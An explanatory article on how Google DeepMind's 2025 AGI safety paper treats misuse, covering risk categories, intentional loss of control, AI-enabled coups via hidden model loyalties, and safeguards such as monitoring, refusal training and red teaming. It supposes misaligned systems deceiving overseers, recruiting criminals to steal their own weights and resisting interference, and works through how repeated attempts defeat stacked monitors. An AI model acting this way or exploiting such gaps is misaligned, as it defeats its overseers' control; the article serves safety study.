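# Misuse in Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to AGI safety

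## The 2025 paper and its four areas of risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that is at least as capable as people at most intellectual tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and researchers study how it could go badly wrong. One of their long-standing concerns is misuse, in which a person with harmful aims uses a powerful AI system to, say, break into a power company's network or make a weapon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for dealing with misuse and other severe risks. Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Google's Gemini models, published the paper on 2 April 2025.

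The paper is 145 pages long and has thirty authors. The first listed is Rohin Shah, who leads the company's work on AGI safety and alignment. Others include Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance whose earlier work influenced how the paper sorts risks.

The paper is a research agenda, which Shah and colleagues call "a roadmap rather than a solution". It covers only technical measures that a developer can apply, though they consider governance at least as important. In the accompanying blog post, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) present the paper as a "starting point" for conversations with the rest of the industry. Legg made a similar point in Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, saying that there is no single step after which everyone will be fine.

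The paper describes what Google DeepMind plans to do, without promising to do it. In December 2025 Rob Wiblin interviewed Shah for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, and asked which parts of the paper he would highlight among the things the company was committing to do. Shah, who was speaking for himself, was wary of the word "committing" and suggested "planning to do" instead. He also said that his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead and does not try to solve every problem on the way to superintelligence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, found little in the paper surprising. He wrote in *Import AI 407* that DeepMind, like the other leading laboratories, combines techniques that each have holes and counts on the holes not lining up.

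### Severe harm, and why waiting fails

The paper covers only severe harm, meaning incidents large enough to significantly harm humanity. For most other risks, Shah and colleagues favour an "observe and mitigate" approach. A developer releases a technology in stages, watches for problems through monitoring, incident reports and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), and tightens the rules where problems appear. They prefer this to early regulation, which they argue can do more harm than good. They cite the deregulation of American airlines, which brought large economic gains without making flying less safe.

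The first observation of severe harm would be the disaster itself. The paper cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent. Scientists there worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation because a test could have caused it.

Shah and colleagues deliberately leave open where severe harm begins. The permanent destruction of humanity clearly counts, and a self-driving car crash does not, because fatal crashes already happen regularly. They write that the cases in between are for society to decide, not Google DeepMind.

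Precaution has a drawback, which the paper calls the evidence dilemma. People who prepare for a danger before it appears have little evidence to go on, and may build safeguards that turn out to be useless or disproportionate. The compromise is to work now on risks that depend on AI abilities researchers can already foresee, and to defer the rest. This only works if AI abilities do not jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow gradually. Progress could still be very fast under this assumption, as long as it is not sudden relative to those inputs.

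Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that this assumption is safe. In *On Google's Safety Plan* (April 2025), he argues that abilities can rise smoothly while the danger appears suddenly, when they pass some threshold and a new strategy starts to work. Misuse seems exposed to this problem, because a model only slightly better than its predecessor could be the first to help an amateur past the one step that used to stop him.

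The paper uses Exceptional AGI to illustrate the level of ability it has in mind. This is the fourth level in "Levels of AGI", a scale that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, and it describes a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The level is only an illustration because different harms depend on different abilities, and no single level marks the point where all the dangers start. The paper covers chatbots, reasoning models, AI agents and some forms of AI that speeds up AI research. It excludes superintelligence and systems whose goals drift as they continue to learn.

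### Four areas, sorted by remedy

Shah and colleagues divide the risks into four areas. One is misuse, in which a user intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm, against the intent of its developer. Their example is a hacker who attacks critical infrastructure with the help of an AI system.

In misalignment, the system itself knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. For example, it might give confident answers that hold up when its human overseers check them, although it knows they are wrong. The paper acknowledges that it uses "knowing" loosely. The term covers any reason for the output that the system could in principle predict, even one that it cannot put into words and that researchers would have to read off its internal activity. So a loan-scoring model with a learned bias against a minority counts as misaligned, whereas a system that jokes about death to a user without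 knowing that the user is at a funeral has made a mistake.

The third area is mistakes, where a short series of outputs directly causes harm that the AI system did not know it would cause. In the paper's example, an AI agent running a power grid is unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out, causing a power cut.

Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one of them at fault. Changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented the harm. One of the paper's examples is a gradual loss of human control as AI systems take over more political and economic responsibilities.

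Dafoe also co-wrote a forerunner of this scheme, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which added a third category, structure, to the then-standard division into misuse and accidents. Its example was the railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one reading of the history, this helped to bring on the First World War, although the railways worked as intended and nobody misused them. The 2025 paper keeps misuse and structure but splits accidents into misalignment and mistakes, according to whether the AI system knew what it was doing. The blog post by Dragan and colleagues blurs this split a little by calling mistakes "accidents", which in the older usage meant any harm from an AI system behaving in unintended ways and so would include misalignment.

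Shah and colleagues aim to put routes to harm in the same area when similar safeguards would block them, and they think the best guide to this is who, if anyone, has bad intent. Protecting a system from a hostile user requires different safeguards than protecting the world from a hostile system, even if both could cause the same blackout. The areas are therefore not defined by the type of damage.

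Loss of control shows how far the paper's classification departs from others. The first International AI Safety Report, by an international panel of experts, treats it as a single risk with three forms, but the paper places each form in a different area. Loss of control is misuse if a person deliberately sets an AI system loose, misalignment if the system breaks free against everyone's wishes, and a structural risk if people slowly hand over their decisions. The reasoning is that safeguards against people who would release an AI on purpose will look much like safeguards against terrorists who want its help with a weapon.

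Misuse is also the most common of the four areas in other classifications of AI risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists several of these classifications, and most have a heading for misuse, malicious use or bad actors. The other headings range from "AI race" to "overreliance".

The areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and Shah and colleagues do not call them a categorisation. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own model weights, the learned numbers that make it up. This would be both misuse and misalignment, and Shah and colleagues advise applying the safeguards for both. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which sorts risks in a similar way, many of more than 1,600 documented AI risks fit no single category.

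Combining safeguards is harder if one kind weakens another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do terrible things. DeepMind's definitions reduce this conflict because they measure both misuse and misalignment against the developer's intent, and a model that faithfully followed a well-meaning developer would refuse to help a terrorist. But the conflict returns if the developer loses control of the model, since anyone who obtained the weights could use the same techniques to retrain it for their own purposes.

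### Why the paper covers only two of the four

Shah and colleagues address two of the four areas, misuse and misalignment, and leave the other two out of scope. They leave out mistakes because they think severe harm from them is much less likely. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well when no adversary is looking for weak spots, and it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely rare. Defences built to withstand an attacker should also catch most mistakes. To reduce the remaining risk, they suggest making systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, having a separate check verify each action before it takes effect, and deploying in stages.

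The paper names two settings where this reassurance is weaker. In research, an AI system might develop a destructive technology without realising what it had made. Competition could also lead militaries to deploy a system before it is ready.

Shah and colleagues set structural risks aside for a different reason. They describe these risks as a much bigger category, in which each risk may need its own solution, and the solution is often a new norm or institution that no AI developer can supply. This is a judgement about what a company can do, and it doesn't imply that these risks are small.

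### A taxonomy of fault

Mowshowitz admires the paper and thinks that solving all four areas would probably give people enough time to deal with any remaining problems. But he objects that the division is "kind of a taxonomy of fault", which sorts risks by who is to blame once harm has happened. The user is to blame for misuse, the AI is to blame for misalignment and, to a lesser degree, for mistakes, and nobody is to blame for structural risks. He says fault is a poor guide to the choices that lead to good outcomes, and he offers two cases that don't fit the division well.

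Mowshowitz calls the first the Whispering Earring problem, after a short story about an earring that gives its wearer unfailingly good advice. A person defers to an AI a little more each year and ends up with no judgement of their own, though nobody misused anything and the AI neither schemed nor erred. He thinks the paper misses this problem by treating it as a structural risk, since only one human is involved. His objection holds for the paper's summary, which defines structural risks by interactions among multiple people, organisations or AI systems and so leaves out one person alone with an assistant. The fuller discussion later in the paper is looser and does cover the case. It allows for causes in "individual human proclivities" and lists AI companions that draw people away from real relationships.

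In the second case, a user makes an honest error and the AI correctly does what the user asked. Mowshowitz would expand the category of mistakes to include human ones. The paper's definition arguably covers this case already, because it depends on what the AI knew, not on who made the error. The harm counts as a mistake if the AI also failed to foresee it, and as misalignment if the AI foresaw it and went ahead against the developer's intent. His criticism applies more strongly to the paper's remedies, which nearly all improve or restrain the AI and do little about the biases of the person instructing it.

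Neither case undermines the paper's treatment of misuse, because neither involves a user who means harm. Fault is a fairly good guide to handling misuse, because a developer who knows that the danger comes from a hostile user knows whose access to restrict. The harder cases involve people who are reckless but not malicious. These came up two years earlier, in the debate under *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, by Krueger (2023). Sebastian Farquhar, later one of the 2025 paper's thirty authors, took Krueger to be worried about catastrophes from negligence, which would sit between accident and misuse. Shah replied in the same thread that calling something an accident does not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them.

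Zwetsloot and Dafoe made a version of the fault objection that does apply to misuse. They warned that looking for a culprit means looking at the last link in a causal chain. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, people first focused on its vision system, but the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake, under pressure to impress a new chief executive. An attack with a badly guarded AI model could have similar causes. The attacker would be at fault, but part of the blame would also lie with the commercial race that pushed the developer to sell the model before its safeguards were ready. The 2025 paper leaves out structural risks, so it offers little to counter that race.

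### Whether AGI is too vague to study

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit research group, criticizes the paper's subject rather than its categories of risk. She considers AGI too loosely defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically", Nolan reports in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, an article for Fortune. A Google spokesperson replied to Fortune that the approach "can apply to more than one definition of AGI" and that a strict definition "is not central to our argument".

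Later work on the definition has mostly agreed with Khlaaf. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) notes the lack of a concrete definition and proposes one based on the abilities of a well-educated adult, a far lower bar than the 99th percentile of skilled adults. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares rival definitions and rates DeepMind's levels well for separating how good a system is from how broad it is, but finds that the link between human percentiles and levels still needs specifying. Google DeepMind's own researchers cited a "lack of empirical grounding" when they proposed a new way of measuring progress in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026).

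For misuse, though, Google's reply holds up. Shah and colleagues say that their four areas apply to AI in general, and they propose testing for misuse by checking whether models have particular dangerous abilities. Experimenters don't have to settle whether a model is an AGI to study whether it can help an amateur make a pathogen.

"Severe harm" is the vague term that matters more here, because it determines which abilities count as dangerous. Mowshowitz accepts a loose threshold in a paper of this kind but says it would not work in a law. A loose threshold is also awkward for a company with a finished model, because someone then has to decide how much damage is too much, and there is no agreed social standard to follow.

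## What counts as misuse

Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user intentionally using an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. The harm need not be severe. A fraudster who uses AI to fake a voice for a scam call is misusing it, and falls outside the paper's scope only because the paper is limited to severe harm.

In the paper's full definition of misuse, using a system includes modifying and deploying it as well as asking it to do things. The extended abstract has a narrower version, in which the user "instructs" the system to take harmful actions. That wording would exclude someone who retrains a model to write malware and posts it online for others without ever giving it an instruction. But the same abstract later describes a human who "deliberately uses" the system, so the narrower wording looks like loose drafting.

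In the accompanying blog post, Dragan and colleagues define misuse as deliberately using an AI system "for harmful purposes". This definition drops two conditions by requiring only a harmful purpose, so failed attacks and harm that the developer fully intended now count as misuse.

Shah and colleagues liken their definition to an older one of "malicious use". *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) considered cases where a person or organisation deploys AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine someone else's security. This definition is wider. It clearly includes an attacker who corrupts the data that a bank's fraud detector learns from, although that attacker is hardly a user of the detector. It also doesn't depend on what the developer wants. A government that builds its own AI to spy on and repress its citizens therefore meets the 2018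 definition but not the 2025 one, because the developer and the user want the same thing.

### Cases at the boundary

The simplest case of misuse is a harmful request. Suppose an amateur who plans to release a pathogen asks a chatbot how to obtain one. This meets every condition for misuse once the pathogen makes people ill. If a novelist sends the same request, it isn't misuse. The two cases differ only in the user's intent, which the developer usually can't see. A safeguard based on the request alone will therefore sometimes block the novelist or let the chatbot help the amateur.

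Running or retraining a stolen model also counts as misuse, because it uses the model against the developer's wishes. This is why Shah and colleagues include securing the weights among their defenses against misuse. But theft makes it less clear who the developer is. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung divide potential misusers into users of a finished system and designers who build or modify one for harmful ends, and they argue that a thief with the weights is effectively a designer. If the thief's retrained model counted as a new system, the thief would be its developer, and the harm would be what the developer intended. The definition therefore counts this case as misuse only if "the developer" means whoever built the original model.

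The definition excludes users who cause harm unintentionally. Other writers use the word more loosely. Brundage and colleagues describe algorithmic bias as an unintentional form of misuse, whereas Shah and colleagues would treat a learned bias as misalignment. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) recommends that developers look for malicious and accidental misuse together, since this is an efficient way to find weak points. That makes sense when testing software, but some safeguards against malicious users, such as vetting customers, do little to prevent honest errors.

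The paper's mixed case, in which a misaligned system recruits a criminal to steal its weights, fits the definition of misuse less neatly than Shah and colleagues suggest. The criminal is working for the system more than using it, and may only want to be paid. The practical reason for calling it misuse is stronger, because defences against a human thief help whether the theft was the human's idea or the system's.

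### Releasing an AI on purpose

A person might also deliberately free an AI system from human control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) classifies loss of control into three kinds, based on whether the AI system actively undermines human control and, if so, whether someone designed or instructed it to. Shah and colleagues divide these kinds among their areas of risk.

| Kind of loss of control | What happens | Area in the 2025 paper |
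|---|---|---|
| Passive | People hand decisions to systems too fast, complex or opaque to oversee, or stop checking them | Structural risks |
| Active, unintentional | A system undermines control although nobody designed or told it to | Misalignment |
| Active, intentional | A system undermines control because someone designed or told it to | Misuse |

People might intentionally release an AI system to cause harm or to protect it from outside interference. Some AI researchers also believe that humanity should cede control to superior machines, and the *International AI Safety Report* quotes a founding figure of modern machine learning who wrote that "we should not resist succession". The following year's edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, adds that people who become emotionally attached to AI systems may try to remove the systems' restrictions for ethical reasons.

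Some of these motives are hard to reconcile with the condition that the user intends harm. Someone who frees an AI out of moral conviction may not regard the result as harm. Shah and colleagues still classify all intentional, active loss of control as misuse, which fits that condition only if the releaser's own view doesn't decide what counts as harm. Brundage and colleagues avoided this problem by judging harm "from the victim's point of view".

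Once a user has deliberately released an AI system, closing the user's account might achieve nothing, so safeguards have to work before the release. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, a single motivated person with a sufficiently capable system might be able to tell it to resist interference and ignore all later requests. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of ChaosGPT, an AI agent instructed to cause harm. It was ineffective, but people might never regain control of a stronger agent told to "survive and spread". In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* found that researchers had done little work on safeguards that act before release, and that there was limited evidence about how many people would want to cause a loss of control.

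The two classifications don't match exactly. The intentional kind includes systems that someone, possibly the developer, designed to escape control. The paper's definition of misuse would not cover cases where the developer did so.

### When the developer intends the harm

Harm that a developer intends does not fit any of the paper's four areas. Misuse, misalignment and mistakes all require harm that the developer did not intend, and structural risks are harms that nobody intends. Shah and colleagues say that the four areas are not exhaustive, so this gap does not contradict their paper. The gap is understandable because a developer wrote the plan for itself, and the plan relies on the developer to decide who gets access.

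The size of the gap depends on whose intent counts as the developer's. An engineer who secretly uses a model against the company's wishes is misusing it, but a chief executive who uses it the same way with the board's approval is not. The definition doesn't settle whether a chief executive who does so without the board's knowledge is misusing it.

Shah and colleagues come close to discussing misuse by an AI company's own leaders when they write that AI systems "may concentrate power in the hands of individuals who control it". Those leaders have more control over the models their company built than almost anyone. But the paper applies the remark only to a bad actor who no longer needs much help from other people. It mentions AI-enabled surveillance and entrenched dictatorship only among the structural risks that it sets aside.

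Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published the same month, focuses on these leaders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that the people most likely to stage a coup with AI are the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Even dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, but AI could replace those people with a workforce loyal to one person. That loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive could order the company's AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on until a later generation was running military robots. Finally, a few insiders could keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, hack into military equipment or plan a takeover.

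Only part of this falls outside DeepMind's definition of misuse. A general who uses a purchased model to stage a coup, against its developer's wishes, is misusing it in the ordinary sense, but a chief executive who plants a secret loyalty in a model may not be. Stopping such an executive requires different safeguards. Forethought recommends auditing models for secret loyalties, building security that even senior executives cannot bypass, and sharing advanced capabilities with several independent parties. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is about companies' internal use of AI, also describes an unplanned seizure of power, in which governments come to depend on a company's systems for critical operations. In DeepMind's terms, this would be a structural risk.

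The coup scenarios assume AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development and strategic planning. Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. A wider definition of misuse would therefore not close the gap on its own, because the developer would still be policing itself. Some checks would have to come from outside the company.

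### How AI makes misuse worse

Shah and colleagues begin by observing that societies are already fairly good at preventing deliberate, severe harm. Police intercept some attacks, and the threat of prison deters many people from attempting one. The paper gives four ways AI could weaken these protections.

Most directly, AI could help people do more harm by giving them expert knowledge of weapons and a large workforce. Many more people could then cause severe harm, and attacks would be more tempting because they could be more destructive. The size of the effect depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether AI helps attackers more than it helps defenders.

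AI could also help attackers evade surveillance, which would make them less likely to be caught and give them less reason to hold back. Shah and colleagues are unsure about the net effect, because AI may also help the authorities counter evasion.

A third reason existing defences could fail is that they take time to adapt. Society will need new laws, norms, monitoring and controls on the spread of dangerous technology. In principle this problem is temporary, but it could last as long as AI changes faster than institutions do.

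The last of the four is automation at scale. One person today can use a car as a weapon, and Shah and colleagues suggest that one person in the future may be able to use a fleet of cars. Automation also removes the need for accomplices, who might refuse to help or might alert the police.

Brundage and colleagues made similar predictions in 2018. They expected AI to make attacks harder to attribute and to reduce the resources needed for them, which would let more people attack more targets.

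### Persuasion and cyberattacks

When the paper came out, most publicly known misuse of AI involved manipulating information, for example with deepfakes that improve a candidate's image or scam calls that impersonate someone. For severe harm, Shah and colleagues focus on persuasion, cybersecurity, biosecurity and other dual-use research, meaning research that people can use for good or harm.

Google DeepMind's paper warns that AI could make political persuasion cheaper or more effective and so destabilise democracies. A system that never tires could also manipulate many people at once through personal conversations. Researchers have since found strong evidence that AI is persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In one, participants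 rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

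The AI systems seemed to win mainly by supplying more information. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human message lengths and writing speeds, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. This supports the paper's concern about scale more than the idea that AI has superhuman skill at argument. Shifting opinions in a conversation of about 14 minutes is still far from destabilising a democracy, where rival campaigns could use the same tools.

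Shah and colleagues expect AI to be especially capable relative to people in cybersecurity, because the work is digital and much has been published about how to attack computer systems. AI could help attackers find zero-days, flaws that a software maker does not yet know about. If AI systems could carry out whole attacks on their own, any motivated person could attack on a much larger scale. In April 2025 the paper described this danger as approaching and noted that an AI system had already found at least one zero-day in real software. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cited emerging research on agents with "high levels of cyber autonomy".

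### Why biological risk ranks first

Shah and colleagues describe two ways AI could increase biological risk. It could help people with relevant skills make a pathogen more potent, easier to target or harder to trace. It could also guide an amateur through acquiring and deploying a dangerous pathogen. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 statement in which international experts warned that AI's growing ability in tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. The statement is expert judgement and does not measure how much AI helps.

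Shah and colleagues rank chemical, radiological and nuclear risks below biological ones because biology seems to strongly favour attackers over defenders, the barrier to entry is relatively low, and a contagious pathogen can keep spreading after its release. The ranking is tentative, as they say there is still significant uncertainty about how much AI adds to biological risk. They also advise vigilance about the other weapons, including the possibility that AI makes nuclear weapons easier to obtain.

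"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" also includes AI research among the dual-use risks. AI that speeds up AI research could lead sooner to systems that pose all the other dangers. Once someone publishes a model's weights, nobody can reliably take them back. This risk only partly fits the definition of misuse, because a researcher could speed up the arrival of a dangerous system without intending any harm.

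## The argument for blocking access to dangerous capabilities

Each of these dangers depends on something a model can do, such as finding flaws in software or guiding an amateur through laboratory work. Shah and colleagues therefore want to prevent severe misuse by keeping bad actors away from dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that would significantly help a person cause severe harm. Their argument has four premises:

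1. To cause severe harm by misusing a model, a person needs a model with a dangerous capability.
2. Tests can show whether a model has one.
3. If it does, safeguards can keep bad actors from getting enough access to cause severe harm.
4. Attacking the safeguards shows whether they are good enough.

The third premise includes the words "enough access" because the safeguards can miss some harmful answers, as long as they stop a bad actor from getting all the help needed to cause severe harm.

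Shah and colleagues want to test models before applying safeguards, because safeguards get in the way of legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers, and slow down development and release. They want to use safeguards only on models that need them.

The other safeguards also depend on keeping the model's weights secret. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on their own computers, where nobody monitors them or checks their identity. With a little extra training, they can often also stop the model from refusing harmful requests.

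### From a threat to a test

One of the paper's examples is a model that can help an amateur build a bioweapon. The developer starts with threat modelling, which means working out who might try this, how, and how much damage they could do. The developer has to judge what the amateur already knows, which steps would normally stop them, and which of those steps a model could help with.

Developers make these judgements in different ways. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) compares the published safety policies of twelve developers. One policy refers to "low to medium resourced actors", another defines a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in the field, and some don't describe the attackers who might use biological and similar weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

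The next step is to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which access to the model would significantly increase the amateur's power to cause severe harm. The increase is relative to the tools he already has, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would find does not cross the threshold. Shah and colleagues admit that their example threshold is too abstract to test as it stands. Making it testable requires deciding how much help is meaningful and which weapons count, which they expect to take an enormous amount of threat modelling.

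*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) shows what a more precise version might look like. It guides experiments that measure how much a model helps non-experts plan an attack. For each type of weapon, it sets a minimum and a maximum level of expertise for participants, and it counts only scenarios with at least 100 casualties. That threshold is probably well below what Shah and colleagues mean by severe harm, so a developer who used it would be erring on the side of caution.

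Nobody can ethically test whether an amateur would succeed in building a weapon, so dangerous capability evaluations use stand-in tasks. Evaluators might give the model multiple-choice questions on the relevant biology, ask it open questions and have a person mark the answers, or have it help volunteers with a difficult but harmless task. A poor result on easy questions is fairly good evidence that the model could not guide an amateur, but a good result is harder to interpret, because a model that passes an exam may still be unable to help someone get an experiment to work.

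A poor result is reassuring only if the testers brought out everything the model can do. They should test a version without safeguards and give it the tools and extra training that a determined attacker would use. Shah and colleagues cite researchers who improved a model's score on a cybersecurity test by up to 20 times, partly by letting it use tools and reason step by step. Testers can always try something more, and Shah and colleagues say that how much effort is appropriate remains an open question.

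Developers can't test constantly, so a model might cross the threshold between tests. They therefore set the alarm below the threshold. This safety buffer might be measured in months or in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. It has to be large enough to give the developer time to prepare safeguards, so its size depends on a forecast of how fast models will improve.

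A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. If the model stays below the alarm threshold, the developer can make an inability safety case, arguing that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm and so needs no special safeguards against the amateur. Once the model has the capability, the developer needs a mitigation-based safety case, arguing that the safeguards will prevent the harm. The paper calls this second kind "red teamed" in its summary and "control" in its main text.

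### What each safeguard contributes

Shah and colleagues discuss six kinds of safeguard and treat none of them as sufficient. Developers already use several of them, according to *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI governance research group GovAI. The survey covers filtering data before training, further training afterwards, monitoring and access control. GovAI also counts pre-release tests as a safeguard, because the results shape the release conditions and the design of the other safeguards.

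Refusal training teaches the model to turn down harmful requests, and it is the first obstacle our amateur would meet. The paper cites evidence that this training mostly changes the first few words of a reply, which may make it easy to get around. Researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on making image classifiers resist deliberately misleading inputs, but the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. Shah and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to make a language model fully resistant to jailbreaks, inputs that trick it into answering.

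**Capability suppression** tries to remove the dangerous ability itself. Ideally, restoring the ability would be as hard as creating it in a model that never had it. That would protect against people who steal the model as well as ordinary users. However, researchers dispute whether current methods for making a trained model "unlearn" something remove the knowledge. Mowshowitz expects unlearning to fail on sufficiently capable models because they would work out the missing knowledge again.

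The alternative is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Shah and colleagues thought this would be expensive and somewhat inaccurate, because someone has to classify every piece of data. The evidence has since improved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites emerging research showing that changes to training data can build strong safeguards into models, though the experiments are expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still calls filtering "deceptively difficult", partly because filters make mistakes and internet text is in so many languages. Successful suppression also has a drawback, because vaccine researchers lose the same help as amateurs.

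**Monitoring** means looking for users who are trying to access dangerous capabilities. A monitor can examine the request, the reply, the user's past conversations or the model's internal activity. To save money, a developer can run a cheap monitor on everything and send only the doubtful cases to a larger model or a person. A stricter monitor catches more attackers but flags more innocent users.

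Monitoring does catch people misusing AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biological misuse. But the company reported these cases itself, and they don't indicate how many people it missed.

**Access restrictions** limit who can use the capability. A developer could give the public a model without advanced biology and offer the full version only to vetted researchers. Shah and colleagues borrow ideas from banking, such as checking government identity documents and lists of suspected terrorists. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* makes a similar proposal for a separate biology service. Users would have to submit a passport and pay perhaps five times the normal price, to discourage unnecessary use. Our amateur might never get access to this service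 unless he borrowed a vetted user's account.

**Weight security** includes giving staff only the access they need, hardening the systems around the model and keeping the weights encrypted even while the model runs. Insiders could get around some traditional measures. Encrypting the weights during use would help, but extending this to training would require large infrastructure changes and make engineers' work harder. An outsider may also be able to make an approximate copy of a model by studying enough of its answers, although the model's refusals might keep dangerous capabilities out of the copy.

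**Societal readiness** instead aims to limit the damage when a bad actor does get access. Shah and colleagues suggest using AI to detect pandemics early, for example from genetic material in wastewater, and to fix software flaws in critical infrastructure. This doesn't support the third premise, but it reduces the harm from the developer's other failures. Governments, hospitals and utilities would have to do much of the work.

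The case for the third premise therefore depends on combining imperfect layers of protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts, and that there is little evidence about how well they work across real-world uses. Developers also differ widely in how much they disclose.

### When the developer's own attacks fail

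Red teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards, is meant to show whether the combined safeguards are strong enough. The testers pick an assumption that the safety case depends on. In the bioweapon example, this might be that the monitors detect requests for help with one particular stage of the work. If the testers find a way past the monitors, the developer has to fix the flaw or show that the safety case still holds despite it.

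Even if the developer's testers find nothing, outsiders still might. Shah and colleagues call it naive to assume otherwise, because a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer's team. Outsiders also far outnumber testers, and only one outsider has to succeed.

Shah and colleagues suggest giving the red team extra advantages. The testers could know exactly how the safeguards work, or attack a version with looser settings. They should also be independent of the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. If an attack fails under these conditions, that is stronger evidence that the safeguards work, but nobody knows how much extra effort by a real attacker each advantage offsets. Shah and colleagues say that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this to overall risk needs more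 research. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, has proposed a five-step process for evaluating misuse safeguards, which it expects to update as the field advances.

An example with invented numbers shows why the amount of effort matters so much. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful requests, and their misses are independent. Together they miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1). A red team that tries ten times will probably find nothing, but an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once.

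The monitors' misses are unlikely to be fully independent. Shah and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of monitor because their failures are "somewhat decorrelated", but they note that research had not yet measured the benefit of doing so. The table shows how the attacker's chance of at least one success changes when the second monitor tends to miss the same requests as the first. It also shows what happens if the developer bans an account the first time a monitor catches it.

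| Share of the first monitor's misses that the second also misses | Joint miss rate | 100 attempts, no bans | One account, with bans | Five accounts, with bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 63% | 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 99% | 5% | 23% |
| 100% (identical blind spots) | 10% | Over 99.9% | 10% | 41% |

In this example, bans help more than a second monitor does, provided that attackers can't easily open new accounts. This is a good reason to check identities. However, the developer will also ban some innocent people, and a more lenient policy gives attackers more attempts.

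One answer would rarely be enough to build a weapon. If the amateur needed three answers from a single account, and each had an independent 1% chance of getting through, he would succeed one time in a million. But a trick that works once will probably work again, so his real chance could be much closer to 1%.

Real safeguards may be weaker than the ones in this example. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, from November 2025, found that skilled attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success, and at least one in a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed.

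### Assumptions about everyone else

Even a developer with excellent safeguards can only control its own models. Shah and colleagues say their approach assumes that dangerous capabilities will arise in frontier models produced by centralised development. This assumption could fail, they say, if a dangerous capability emerged only when several components worked together, each of them easy to reproduce. Safeguards on one component would then achieve little, because a bad actor could build a version without them.

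Mowshowitz points out that many details of the plan also rely on centralised deployment, in which users can reach the model only through its developer. Existing open-weight models do not meet this condition because their developers publish the weights. Even if a single large company trained the model, anyone can download it, remove its refusals and run it unmonitored.

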